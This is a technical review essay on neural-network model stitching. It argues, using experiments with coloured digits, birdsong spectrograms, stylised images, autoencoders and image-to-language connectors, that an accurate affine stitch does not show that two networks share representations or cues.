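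An appendix experiment with VGG19, an older convolutional network, helps separate the two explanations. Smith and colleagues stitched a VGG19 trained on Digit images to itself. When they used Digit images for the stitch, where the background colour is random, accuracy was about the same as without a stitch. When they used Correlated images, accuracy rose above that baseline. Extra training was available in both cases, but colour was a useful cue only in the Correlated images. They also tried an untrained sender. On Digit images it did worse the deeper the cut, as in Bansal and colleagues' control, but on Correlated images it did better than the network's own early layers. The experiment covered only one network, but we would expect this pattern if the stitch learns to feed colour to a receiver trained on shape.

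A defender of stitching could reply that Bansal and colleagues trained the networks and the stitch on the same dataset, so a stitch into a Digit receiver should be trained on Digit images. A stitch that passes on only colour would be useless on those images. But the experimenter would have to know about the shortcut beforehand to choose them. Someone with two networks trained on Correlated, one of which happened to learn shape, would naturally train the stitch on Correlated too.

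### The leak objection

A more serious objection to the first experiment is that the Colour sender may preserve shape information. Its input images contain digits, and although it has no reason to use their shapes, it may pass them on anyway. The networks could then be compatible because the sender's activations contain the shape information the receiver was trained to read.

Networks often keep information that they were not trained to use. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained convolutional networks to classify images by shape, texture or colour, with the three varying independently. They then used a linear classifier to decode each feature from the upper layers. Training partly suppressed the features that the task did not need, but the classifier could still decode them at rates above chance. In AlexNet, it could decode colour perfectly from the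 last convolutional layer even before the network was trained.

Smith and colleagues ran a similar check with grey digits and untrained ResNet-18 networks. A linear classifier on the activations recognized about 98% of the digits at the shallowest point and still about 83% just before the network's own classifier. Random filters therefore preserve much of the information about shape. A Colour-Only sender, which never learned about shape, could also preserve it when given images that contain digits.

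If a leak does explain the result, only part of the usual interpretation holds. Stitching would correctly indicate that the sender's activations contain shape information, but it would still be misleading about how the sender decides, because the Colour network does not use shape when it names a colour. Whether this counts as similarity depends on whether similarity refers to the information in a network's activations or the information the network uses. Smith and colleagues are mainly interested in what a network uses, since that determines whether it will fail when a shortcut stops working.

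### Taking the digits away

The second experiment rules out any leak of shape information. Smith and colleagues stitched a Colour-Only sender to receivers trained on ordinary grey MNIST digits, then trained and tested the stitch on plain colour patches, which contain no strokes, edges or outlines. No network in the experiment had seen both colours and digits. The hybrid is correct if it answers "0" for one colour, "1" for the next, and so on.

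The stitched network classified 100% of the patches correctly at every joining point. The unstitched receivers scored 99.0% on grey digits, so the networks are fully stitch-compatible by the paper's criterion.

The 99.0% is for reading handwriting and the 100% is for telling ten colours apart, which is much easier, so the extra point does not mean that the colour sender improved the receiver. Through an affine stitch, the late layers of a digit reader can produce all ten of their outputs, correctly matched to ten colours, without any information about shape. Stitching can therefore succeed even when the sender does not supply the cue that the receiver learned.

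Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their second experiment deliberately departs from the original setting, because the stitching task is no longer the receiver's task. They argue, with good reason, that this is necessary to exclude a leak. In the original setting, the baseline is the receiver's accuracy on the stitching images, so those images have to contain the receiver's cue, and a sender that sees the cue might always pass it on. The first experiment allows such a leak but stays closer to normal practice, and someone who only stitches on the receiver's own task could object that the second tests something else. The second experiment also doesn't show whether shape leaked in the first, only that the stitch could have worked without it.

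A further test would be to run the first experiment's hybrids on images whose colour and digit disagree, such as a 3 on the colour that belongs to 7, and see which answer they give. Athanasiadis and colleagues later made a similar comparison with small coloured pixels added to photographs, and found that soft label matching and direct matching can also exploit such cues.

Smith and colleagues ran two controls for the second experiment. In one, they replaced the colour sender with an untrained network. In the other, they stitched the grey-digit network to itself and showed it colour patches. Both hybrids scored 100% at every layer, as the original had. Training the sender on colour made no measurable difference, because ten plain colours stay distinguishable through almost any set of convolutions.

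The self-stitch also complicates the claim that these networks represent different information. It shows that the digit reader, trained only on grey images, keeps the ten colours apart in its activations all the way to its last layer. Both networks' activations therefore contain the colour of a patch, though the networks differ in what they were trained to do with it. Smith and colleagues see the success of untrained senders as support for their argument, since it shows that a stitch needs only activations that separate the classes, whatever the separation is based on. They extend the idea to clustered random noise and to digits with shifted labels.

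The sender's training does matter when the stitching task is harder. In the reverse experiment, the receiver is the Colour-Only network and the stitching task is grey digits. A sender trained on digits did best, an untrained sender came second, and the receiver's own early layers did worst. This ranking matches how well each sender would be expected to separate handwritten digits, not how closely it resembles the receiver.

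### Weaker stitches and other architectures

Perhaps the stitch is simply too powerful, and a more restricted one would join only networks that use the same cue. Smith and colleagues tested this by adding an L1 penalty to the training objective:

minimise over s: classification loss + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the stitch's weights)

The penalty pushes weights towards zero, more strongly as λ increases. Smith and colleagues used it on two joins, one from a network trained to name the background colour to one trained to name the digit, and the other from the colour network to itself. With no penalty, accuracy is above 99% everywhere. With λ = 0.01, the colour-to-digit join is at least 99.9% accurate at all six points tested and the colour-to-colour join is 100% accurate. Smith and colleagues note that even at this strength the penalty makes up most of the total loss. Larger penalties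 damage both joins.

| Joining point | Colour into digit, λ = 0.1 | Colour into itself, λ = 0.1 | Colour into digit, λ = 1 | Colour into itself, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shallowest) | 96.1% | 98.7% | 53.4% | 54.1% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 22.2% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 88.2% | 49.0% | 81.6% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 85.7% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 66.1% | 23.1% | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| 6 (before the classifier) | 99.9% | 89.0% | 9.7% | 10.3% |

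None of these restrictions breaks the cross-cue join while leaving the self-stitch working, as a useful one would. At λ = 0.1, the cross-cue join is more accurate than the self-stitch at four of the six points. At λ = 1, both are no better than guessing at the two deepest points. The figures also vary erratically from one layer to the next, so some of the failures probably reflect how the training went. Restrictions other than small weights might do better.

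Results on other architectures are sometimes weaker. Smith and colleagues repeated the first experiment on four sets of starting weights with VGG19, which lacks the skip connections that carry activations past some of a ResNet's layers. Most senders matched or beat the baseline at all five joining points, but some hybrids did worse than the baseline.

They also tried a small network modelled on LeNet, one of the earliest convolutional designs. The receiver was trained on grey digits, and the reference accuracy was 88.2%.

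| Joining point | Colour-patch sender | Correlated sender |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 76.9% | 79.1% |
| First pooling layer | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| Second convolution | 97.9% | 93.2% |
| Second pooling layer | 97.3% | 92.9% |

Both senders fall at least nine points below the reference at the two shallow cuts and exceed it at the two deeper ones, where the colour-patch sender does better than the one trained on coloured digits. Smith and colleagues trained these stitches for only ten passes and think longer training might produce more successes. Untrained senders failed on this network at first, but some succeeded when the team repeated the experiment with other random seeds.

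Smith and colleagues argue that the failures don't matter, because if stitching sometimes joins networks that use different cues, a successful stitch can't prove that two networks use the same one. They are right about proof, but a successful stitch could still be evidence of a shared cue, because a test with occasional false positives can be informative. How informative it is depends on how often stitching joins networks that use different cues and how often it joins networks that use the same cue. In the ResNet-18 experiments on Correlated images, stitching joined both kinds of pair at every layer, so success there gave no information about whether two networks used the same cue.

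### What the receiver gets from the stitch

Accuracy does not show whether the receiver processes activations from different senders in the same way, so Smith and colleagues measured numerical rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of activations varies. They recorded the activations at the receiver's first convolution after the stitch for all test images, then computed the singular values of their covariance matrix, which measure how much the activations vary along each direction. The rank is the number of these values that exceed a thousandth of the largest.

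At the cuts before the second and third blocks, the rank clearly differed between a Digit sender and a Correlated sender, even though both hybrids beat the baseline. The receiver evidently reached the same answers from activations with a different structure.

Smith and colleagues treat only a difference in rank as evidence, because two sets of activations can have the same rank and contain different information. They note that other measures of compression might give different results. Even a difference in rank is weak evidence about cues, because the rank also changed when they stitched the Digit network to itself, where the sender and receiver had learned exactly the same thing. Rank also counts every direction in which activations vary, including any that later layers ignore.

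### Swapping sender and receiver

Bansal and colleagues also took an improvement in the receiver as a sign that the sender had the better representation. Smith and colleagues tested this by swapping sender and receiver. The table gives accuracy on Correlated images with the stitch before the first block, averaged over five sets of starting weights.

| Network | Alone | As receiver, from Digit | As sender, into Digit |
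|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-Only | 0.686 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| Colour | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Correlated | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| Digit | 0.978 | 0.996 | 0.995 |

Putting Colour-Only's first layer into the Digit network raises accuracy from 0.978 to 0.999, and putting Digit's first layer into the Colour-Only network raises it from 0.686 to 0.985. The two layers can't each be better than the other, so a rise in accuracy doesn't always mean that the new layer is better than the one it replaced.

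Only this pair produces the contradiction at this joining point. Digit's first layer lowers the Correlated network's accuracy and doesn't change the Colour network's, although neither had much room to improve. Smith and colleagues report that a Digit sender raises the accuracy of both at some other layers.

In the Digit row, stitching the Digit network to itself raises its accuracy from 0.978 to 0.995 (0.996 in the receiver column), even though the sender's first layer is the same as the receiver's. The stitch therefore does more than translate. The batch normalization steps don't increase what the stitch itself can represent, as Bansal and colleagues said, but any trainable layer lets a frozen network adapt to new data, and the Correlated images contain a new cue.

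This suggests using the self-stitch as the baseline, as Mai and colleagues did with satellite images. The Digit network gains 2.1 points from a Colour-Only sender, but it gains 1.7 from its own first layer, so at most 0.4 points can be credited to the sender. Without a matching self-stitch for Colour-Only on Correlated images, we can't tell whether the contradiction would remain after this correction. But an untrained sender also beat Digit's own early layers on these images. Random filters are unlikely to represent digits better than trained ones, though they may preserve more of the colour.

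Stitching in both directions does not expose the difference in cues either. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers and found that accuracy often depended heavily on which network was the sender. They recommend dividing each hybrid's accuracy by the unstitched receiver's accuracy and keeping the lower ratio. For Digit and Colour-Only the ratios are 0.999 / 0.978, or about 1.02, and 0.985 / 0.686, or about 1.44, so even the lower one is above 1, the value for a perfect match. The lower ratio is 1.00 for Digit and Colour and 0.98 for Digit and Correlated. All three lower ratios exceed 0.95, the threshold Almudévar and Ortega use for high similarity in their own analysis.

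These scores are consistent with their definition, which makes similarity relative to a task. On Correlated images, the colour and the shape each determine the label, so activations that preserve either one contain nearly all the information about the label. A score based on the label therefore can't show which of the two a network preserved. A more detailed task could show this. For example, if the task were to name both the digit and the colour of images in which they vary independently, the sender would have to supply both.

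## Does stitching still work across unrelated datasets and modalities?

Coloured digits are an unusually easy stitching task, since even an untrained network keeps ten plain colours apart. Smith and colleagues then tested harder material, including photographs, birdsong and images with altered textures. They offer these results only as support for the controlled experiments with digits, and the results are much more mixed. Most joins between trained networks fail by the paper's own criterion, and whether a join passes often depends on the choice of baseline.

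### Photographs into a birdsong network

All the classifiers in these experiments are ResNet-50s, a deeper version of ResNet-18. Smith and colleagues trained one from scratch to recognise ten classes of bird from spectrograms, which are images that plot a sound's pitch over time, and it reached 77.98% accuracy. The other network was a standard pretrained ImageNet classifier.

The paper is inconsistent about which network is the sender. In its abstract and its description of the experiment, the birdsong network is stitched into the ImageNet network, but in its introduction and results table, the ImageNet network is stitched into the birdsong network. The baseline is consistent with the table, because it is the receiver's accuracy, and 77.98% is the accuracy of the birdsong network. So the ImageNet network is the sender, and the stitching task uses photographs from the first ten ImageNet classes.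 As with the colour patches, each class of photograph has one of the receiver's outputs as its correct answer. The experiment uses no birdsong after the receiver's own training.

A second pair of networks is a natural-image version of the colour and shape pair. ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. Geirhos and colleagues had made Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset in which local texture no longer predicts the label, so a network has to use shape. Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained on these stylised images to one trained on standard ImageNet, in both directions, always using the sender's images and labels as the stitching task.

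| Cut before | ImageNet into birdsong | ImageNet into stylised | Stylised into ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 15.4% | 58.4% | 10.6% |
| Block 2 | 19.0% | 58.6% | 11.2% |
| Block 3 | 25.0% | 61.5% | 17.6% |
| Block 4 | 46.2% | 65.3% | 30.3% |
| Block 5 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| Linear classifier | 88.4% | 74.3% | 49.2% |
| *Receiver alone, its own task* | 77.98% | 56.18% | 76.13% |
| *Receiver alone, stitching task* | 6.59% | 60.18% | 7.15% |

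These are top-1 accuracies, which count only the network's first guess, and each comes from a single run. (The paper's table has five residual blocks, but a standard ResNet-50 has four groups of them, so it is unclear how much of the receiver remains at the fifth cut.)

According to the abstract, networks "trained to solve entirely different tasks on different data modalities" can be stitched successfully. For the birdsong pair, this is true only at the last of six cuts, where the receiver supplies just its linear classifier. At the first cut, the hybrid scores 15.4%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. The fifth cut falls just short of success. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with a test set of 500 photographs. A set that small would give a standard error of about two percentage points at 75.6% accuracy.

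The pair also passes at the fifth cut on top-5 accuracy, with 98.6% against 96.07%. This measure counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores, so with only ten classes, guessing gives 50%.

"Different data modalities" needs some qualification too, because the birdsong experiment uses spectrograms, which are pictures. Both networks have the same architecture, so their activations have matching shapes at every cut, as the usual 1×1 convolution requires. *BioX-Bridge* (2025), which transfers knowledge between types of biological signal, points out that such a stitch assumes similar representations and aligned dimensions, and that this assumption breaks down across modalities. The birdsong experiment keeps the dimensions aligned and changes only what the pictures depict.

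### What the last cut can show

At the last cut, the result says almost nothing about the birdsong network. Let u be the sender's final list of activations. The stitch turns it into z = Wu + b, and the receiver's classifier turns z into ten scores, Vz + c. Together they compute

scores = (VW)u + (Vb + c)

V has ten rows, one for each bird. If no row is a linear combination of the others, a suitable W can make VW any ten-row matrix, and a suitable b can produce any constant term. The hybrid can therefore be any linear classifier on the ImageNet network's final activations, whatever the receiver learned about birds, and in principle a V filled with random numbers would work equally well.

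The 88.4% measures how well a linear classifier can separate ten ImageNet classes using the features of a network trained on those same classes, so a high score is unsurprising.

This also explains why accuracy rises with depth here but fell in Lenc and Vedaldi's experiment with scenes and objects. They used the receiver's task, so a deeper cut replaced more of the layers trained for it. Because the birdsong experiment uses the sender's task, a deeper cut keeps more of the layers trained for that task. At the first cut, the birdsong network has to tell the photographs apart almost entirely on its own, and it does this badly.

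Smith and colleagues say a better stitch might make stitching work at the early cuts. They trained every stitch in these experiments for 20 epochs with one learning rate and no tuning. Stitching also failed at the first two cuts in another case, where random clusters were used in place of a sender, and for that case they suggest slightly longer training.

This is more plausible for birdsong than it might seem. Ten ImageNet classes contain about 13,000 training photographs, so 20 passes in batches of 128 give the stitch about 2,000 updates, compared with about 200,000 for a stitch trained on all thousand classes. The learning rate was also a hundredth of the one used to train the birdsong network.

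Still, the gap at the first cut is more than 60 points, and the most effective remedy from the related-task experiments can't be used here. Mai and colleagues got shallow cuts to work by first training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own final activations for the same image. A birdsong network's activations for a photograph are useless as a target because that network classifies the photographs no better than chance. If longer training did work at the first cut, the result would be much stronger than the 88.4%, because the stitched network would use almost all of the birdsong network.

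### Two baselines, opposite verdicts

The last two rows of the results table give the receiver's accuracy on its own task and on the stitching task. Smith and colleagues use the higher of the two as the baseline. For two of the three pairs, that is the accuracy on the receiver's own task. The exception is the stylised network, which classifies ordinary photographs better (60.18%) than the stylised images it was trained on (56.18%).

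| Pair | Cuts that pass, receiver on its own task | Cuts that pass, receiver on the stitching task |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into birdsong | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| ImageNet into stylised | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Stylised into ImageNet | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Five of the eighteen hybrids pass when judged against the harder baseline for each pair, but all eighteen pass against the easier one, including the birdsong hybrid that gets 85% of its photographs wrong.

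The harder baseline is somewhat arbitrary because it comes from a different task. Its value, 77.98%, depends on how hard the recordings are to classify and how thoroughly the experimenters trained the network. If more tuning had raised it to 89%, the hybrid at the last cut could still have reached 88.4%, since any linear classifier is available there, but it would have failed, and the birdsong pair would have had no successes by top-1 accuracy. If the network had reached only 75%, an unchanged 75.6% at the fifth cut would have counted as a success. Smith and colleagues lowered this baseline to correct an error in their original manuscript, and the verdicts did not change. They also argue that further tuning of the birdsong network would neither help nor hurt their case, which seems right for their general argument but not for this row of the table.

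A third comparison, with the sender's own accuracy on the stitching task, is often more informative. It shows roughly how accurate a hybrid could be at the last cut, where the hybrid is a linear classifier on the sender's features. The ImageNet network classifies 76.13% of ordinary photographs correctly by itself and 74.3% through the stylised network's classifier, a loss of less than two percentage points.

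### Why the stylised network fails as a sender

The same comparison makes the worst result in the table look less bad. The stylised network joined to the ImageNet network never gets above 49.17%, far below the baseline of 76.13%. But the stylised network on its own classifies only 56.18% of stylised images correctly, and the hybrid at its best keeps about seven-eighths of that accuracy. To match the baseline at the last cut, the hybrid would have to beat the stylised network by about 20 points on that network's own task, using its features.

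Smith and colleagues give much the same explanation. They think the stitching fails because the stylised network performs poorly on its task, either because stylised images are harder to classify or because Geirhos and colleagues weren't aiming for the highest possible accuracy. They suggest that a better stylised network might stitch successfully, but they didn't train one to test this.

This explanation fits the last two cuts well but the early ones less well. At the first cut, the hybrid scores 10.6%, only about three points above the ImageNet network alone on stylised images. Nearly all of the hybrid's layers there come from the ImageNet network, which relies on texture, and texture no longer predicts the label. The hybrid doesn't contain the sender's late layers, so better ones would make no difference.

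In the other direction, the stitch passes from the third block onwards and falls short by less than two points at the first two cuts. Smith and colleagues count this as more evidence that stitching can't separate networks with different biases. It is weaker evidence than the coloured digits, because the two datasets contain the same thousand classes and versions of the same photographs, and ordinary photographs contain both texture and shape. The ImageNet network may well pass on some shape information, and the stylised network can already classify ordinary photographs without any stitch.

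### Turning clothes into digits

The hybrids described so far were all classifiers. Smith and colleagues also stitched autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image into a short list of numbers (here 128) with an encoder and rebuild it with a decoder. Moschella and colleagues had earlier joined two autoencoders trained on the same handwritten digits from different starting weights. Smith and colleagues instead paired a decoder trained on the MNIST digits with an encoder trained on either Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes and bags, or the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

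With classifiers, an experimenter can arbitrarily pair the first ImageNet class with the first bird class. It is less obvious what image an MNIST decoder should produce from a picture of a coat, and the paper tests two options.

In *class mapping*, the experimenter pairs the classes by hand, for instance bags with 0s and coats with 1s. Each picture of a coat gets a randomly chosen 1 as its target, and the stitch learns to minimise the squared distance between the decoder's output and that target. Since nothing about a coat predicts which 1 it will get, the output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the 1s, and the resulting digits are indeed blurry.

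*Embedding mapping* uses no labels. It takes a batch of clothes and a batch of digits, encodes each with its own encoder, and passes the codes for the clothes through the stitch. An algorithm then pairs every stitched code with a different digit code so that the total distance is as small as possible. Training reduces

loss = sum over pairs of ‖s(a) − b‖²

where a is the code for a picture of clothing, s(a) is the stitched code and b is the digit code paired with it. In effect, the stitch moves one cloud of points until it lies on top of another. The digits it produces are clearer than those from class mapping.

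The evidence in both cases is a figure showing example inputs and the digit-like images they produced. These examples show that the decoder works with codes from an encoder it wasn't trained with. But the decoder had learned to draw only digits, and the loss for embedding mapping directly rewards codes near those of real digits, so almost any set of inputs with enough variety might give the same result. The examples don't show whether two similar coats become the same digit, which is harder to establish. For class mapping, running a digit classifier on the outputs and counting how many coats became 1s could have tested this.

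### From images to language

Image captioning is a more demanding test of the same idea because the receiver can produce any sentence. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022), the receiver is GPT-J, a six-billion-weight language model trained only on text. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a vector before its first layer. Merullo and colleagues used a single linear map to turn an image encoder's output into vectors of the same length, which GPT-J receives in place of words. They trained the map on captioned images and kept the encoder and GPT-J frozen. The paper describes this as a form of stitching.

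The encoders in the comparison were trained with different amounts of language. BEIT was trained to predict hidden parts of images, without labels. NF-ResNet was trained to name the thousand ImageNet classes, and CLIP to match images to full captions. The caption score in the table, CIDEr-D, is higher when a caption shares informative words with human captions. COCO and NoCaps are two sets of test images, and the last column shows accuracy on questions about images after four worked examples.

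| Image encoder | Caption score, COCO | Caption score, NoCaps | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet, untrained | 4.8 | 5.0 | 37.4% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 18.9 | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet | 36.2 | 28.5 | 39.2% |
| BEIT, then trained on class labels | 51.0 | 45.3 | not given |
| CLIP | 54.9 | 43.9 | 40.3% |

The untrained encoder fails at captioning, so the sender's training matters a great deal here, unlike with colour patches. Among the three original encoders, those trained with more language produce better captions. On photographs of fifty kinds of animal, the captions name the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet, 13% with BEIT and 0.4% with the untrained network.

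Question answering gives a more sober picture. GPT-J gets 37.0% with no image at all, so even CLIP adds only about three points, and BEIT's contribution makes the answers worse. (Without worked examples CLIP adds more, raising accuracy from 20.6% to 33.3%.)

Merullo and colleagues conclude that language models and vision models organise concepts in similar ways, and that language in the encoder's training makes them more alike. The encoders also differ in other ways, including architecture and the number of vectors they pass to GPT-J (from 2 to 196). The comparison in the fourth row of the table avoids many of these differences, and it shows that further training on class labels more than doubled BEIT's caption scores.

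The retrained BEIT in that row beat CLIP on NoCaps even though its training had included category labels but no sentences. This suggests that captioning depends on whether the encoder separates the categories that captions name. Linear classifiers trained on the encoders' features support this, since plain BEIT separated fine categories less well than the other two pretrained encoders even without a language model involved. If so, language in training helps mainly because it teaches an encoder to distinguish categories such as squirrels and rabbits. Smith and colleagues found something similar with classifiers, where a hybrid could do well once the sender had separated the classes.

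When the captions named the wrong animal, it was usually a similar one, and this was about equally true for all three pretrained encoders. Merullo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that even BEIT transfers coarse concepts. They may be right, but an encoder that represents seals and dolphins similarly would produce the same errors under any assignment of names. A captioning version of the shifted-digits test would help. It would swap the animal names consistently throughout the training captions and test whether a linear map learns the false names as easily as the true ones. If it did, the similarity between the two models' concepts would have played no part.

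### What newer language models add

Later work mostly confirms the advantage of encoders trained with language. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) joined three image encoders to three frozen language models through a small three-layer network. On a ten-point scale for caption quality, pairs with CLIP or SigLIP scored between 6.6 and 7.1, while pairs with DINOv2, which was trained without text, scored between 4.3 and 4.5.

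Krojer and colleagues also examined what the stitch passes to the language model. For each image patch, they searched a large collection of captions for the five words whose activations in the language model were most similar to the patch's, then asked GPT-5 whether any of them fitted the picture. For most combinations, GPT-5 found a fitting word for 60% to 85% of patches. DINOv2 did about as well as the others despite its worse captions, and replacing the three-layer network with a linear map made almost no difference.

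The stitching task made a large difference. Krojer and colleagues retrained the connector between CLIP and the language model OLMo on a question with only two possible answers, whether an object is at the top or the bottom of the picture. The share of image patches with fitting words fell from 72% to 38%, and none of the closest words matched those from the captioning version. Changing the random seed instead left about half of the closest words the same. So the same two frozen networks can be joined in a way that matches images to fitting words or in a way that largely doesn't, depending on how much the task requires, and the birdsong experiment required very little because it used only ten arbitrary labels.

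Image vectors can work in a language model even when they look unlike the text its early layers normally process. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP to the small language model Gemma-2-2b with a linear map. They found that image activations matched the model's language features only from about layer 18 of 26. Krojer and colleagues found fitting words from the input onwards, but they compared each patch with text activations from every layer, and the closest matches for patches in early layers generally came from the model's middle layers.

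At the largest scale, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, used a nonlinear network with about 50 million weights to connect an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only model with 743 billion weights. The combined model scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with pictures. Without the pictures, it scored 42.3%, so the images added 14.5 points, and most of the score came from the language model's knowledge and guessing. On questions that require comparing several images, the gain was under two points.

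Lee and colleagues then tested whether the visual processing happens before the language model or inside it. A linear classifier on the connector's output could already separate an object from its background almost perfectly, and all 78 layers of the language model together added very little. They conclude that the encoder and connector supply the concepts and the language model translates them into words. This division of labour is much like the one at the deep cuts in the birdsong experiment, although here the language model also has to reason about what it receives.

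All these connectors were trained on images paired with text or with questions and answers, so it is unclear how much of the match the training itself created. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) uses no such pairs to map image encoders trained without captions into text encoders. The map must be orthogonal, meaning it can rotate or reflect points but can't change the distances between them. Fitting each pair of encoders separately failed in 68 of 105 attempts. Pooling several encoders of each modality, and using the fact that they had processed the same images or the same texts, eliminated the failures.

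An affine stitch can move ten well-separated clusters almost anywhere, but a rotation can align two sets of clusters only if the distances between clusters are already roughly the same in both. Successful stitching with a rotation is therefore much better evidence of shared structure than a high score with a trained affine stitch. Rotation worked here even though the encoders had never been trained on captions.

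## Why can a stitch join networks that share no information?

The late layers of a classifier with ten equally common classes need only 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of information about each input to get the answer right. If the sender's activations fall into ten separate groups, one for each class of input, the stitch can supply those bits regardless of how the sender formed the groups. It only has to move each group to a region where the receiver gives the answer that the experimenter has paired with that class.

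Smith and colleagues find this explanation more plausible than the idea that their networks had converged on a shared understanding of reality. They describe the stitch and receiver together as a "complex but fixed probe". (A probe is a classifier that researchers train on activations to find out what they contain.)

### A worked example

Suppose both networks have only two activations at the cut and each sorts its inputs into three classes. The sender's classes might be three kinds of animal, and the receiver's might be three spoken words. The centre of a class cluster is the average of the activation vectors in that class.

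| Class | Sender's centre | Receiver's centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (−1, √3) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, −√3) |

The receiver's late layers assign each input to the class with the nearest centre. The stitch is an affine map Wv + b that must send each of the sender's centres to the receiver's centre in the same row.

The first centre is the origin, which W leaves in place, so b must be (2, 0). Multiplying W by (1, 0) gives its first column, so that column plus (2, 0) must equal (−1, √3), which makes it (−3, √3). In the same way, the second column must be (−3, −√3). The stitch is therefore

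s(x, y) = (2 − 3x − 3y, √3x − √3y)

and it sends all three centres exactly where they should go.

Real activations scatter around their centres. An input of class 2 might give (0.9, 0.1) instead of (1, 0), a deviation of 0.14. The stitch sends this point to about (−1, 1.39), which is 0.35 from the receiver's centre for class 2. The deviation has grown, but the receiver's centres are about 3.5 apart, so the point is still more than 3 from the other two and the receiver classifies it correctly.

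Now suppose the experimenter shifts the labels, so that the correct answer is 2 for class 1, 3 for class 2 and 1 for class 3. The same calculation gives b = (−1, √3) and the columns (0, −2√3) and (3, −√3). This stitch is just as accurate and no harder to find. There are six ways to pair three classes with three answers, each with its own affine map, and the training labels alone determine which map the stitch learns.

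### When such a map exists

Take k sender centres μ₁, …, μₖ and any k targets ν₁, …, νₖ in the receiver's activation space. An affine map that sends each centre to its target must satisfy

W(μᵢ − μ₁) = νᵢ − ν₁ for every i, with b = ν₁ − Wμ₁

A suitable W exists for every choice of targets exactly when the sender's centres are affinely independent, meaning that no centre is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to one. For example, three points are affinely independent unless they lie on a line.

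k affinely independent centres need at least k − 1 dimensions, and late layers usually have more than enough. ResNet-18 has 512 activations just before its classifier, and ResNet-50 has 2,048, so ResNet-50 has enough even for one centre per class in the thousand-class ImageNet dataset. If k centres are placed at random in k − 1 or more dimensions, they are almost certain to be affinely independent.

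A stitch can also succeed without meeting this condition, because each cluster can land anywhere in the right region. The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on a line, so no affine map sends them to the three receiver centres above. But an affine map can send them to (0.5, −2), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 2), each of which is nearest to a different centre.

But affine independence doesn't guarantee high accuracy. If the clusters are wide compared with the distances between them, some points will fall on the wrong side of a boundary wherever the stitch maps the centres.

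### Why early layers are harder

The worked example allows any affine map between the two sets of activations. A 1×1 convolution must apply the same W and b at every position in the grid, which is a severe restriction at an early layer.

On MNIST images, the activations before ResNet-18's second block form a 7-by-7 grid with 64 channels. The centre of each class cluster is a grid of 49 vectors, so the ten centres contain 490 vectors. To reproduce the receiver's ten centres exactly, the stitch would have to send each of these vectors to its own target. But an affine map on 64 channels can send at most 65 vectors to arbitrary targets. The table lists these counts for the other cuts in a standard ResNet-18.

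| Cut before | Positions | Channels | Vectors to place | Vectors the stitch can place freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 1 and 2 | 49 | 64 | 490 | 65 |
| Block 3 | 16 | 128 | 160 | 129 |
| Block 4 | 4 | 256 | 40 | 257 |
| Classifier | 1 | 512 | 10 | 513 |

From the fourth block onwards, the stitch can place every class centre anywhere. At earlier cuts it can't, but it may still succeed because the receiver's remaining layers can give the right answer for many grids other than its own class centres.

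Plain colour patches are an easier case. Nearly every position in the grid covers the same colour, so each class supplies roughly one vector instead of 49. This may partly explain why a stitch could join the colour patches to a digit reader at every layer.

### Neural collapse

Classifiers tend to produce well-separated class clusters in their late layers because their training rewards it. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens when training continues after a network already classifies almost all of its training images correctly. They used seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, and three families of convolutional networks. In the last layer before the classifier, four things happened together:

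- The activations for each class drew closer and closer to their class centre.
- The class centres moved to equal distances from their overall average and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The classifier's weight vectors lined up with the class centres.
- The network's decision became a choice of the nearest class centre.

This is called neural collapse. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class centres, measured from the overall average, approaches −1/(C − 1). For three classes the cosine is −1/2, which is an angle of 120 degrees, so the receiver's centres in the worked example are those of a fully collapsed three-class network.

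The corners of such an arrangement are always affinely independent, so a fully collapsed sender meets the condition for an exact affine map, whatever its classes are and whatever cues it uses to recognise them. A collapsed receiver has one clear target for each of its answers.

The arrangement is also completely symmetric. If two collapsed classifiers have the same number of classes, a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and a change of scale will align their class centres under any pairing of the classes. Even a stitch restricted to rotations would therefore succeed with arbitrary labels. This restriction is informative only when the distances between clusters differ enough to identify the right pairing.

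Real networks only approach this ideal. Papyan and colleagues trained their networks for at least 300 passes through the data and measured collapse on the training images, whereas stitching scores come from test images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran found that a ResNet-18 collapsed on its CIFAR-10 training images but not on the test images.

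Collapse is also much weaker on difficult datasets. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports a ratio of within-class to between-class variation of about 0.0001 for MNIST and above 1 for ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse after a standard amount of training on any of four image and text datasets. Smith and colleagues trained their small networks for only four passes through the data, so those networks probably hadn't fully collapsed either.

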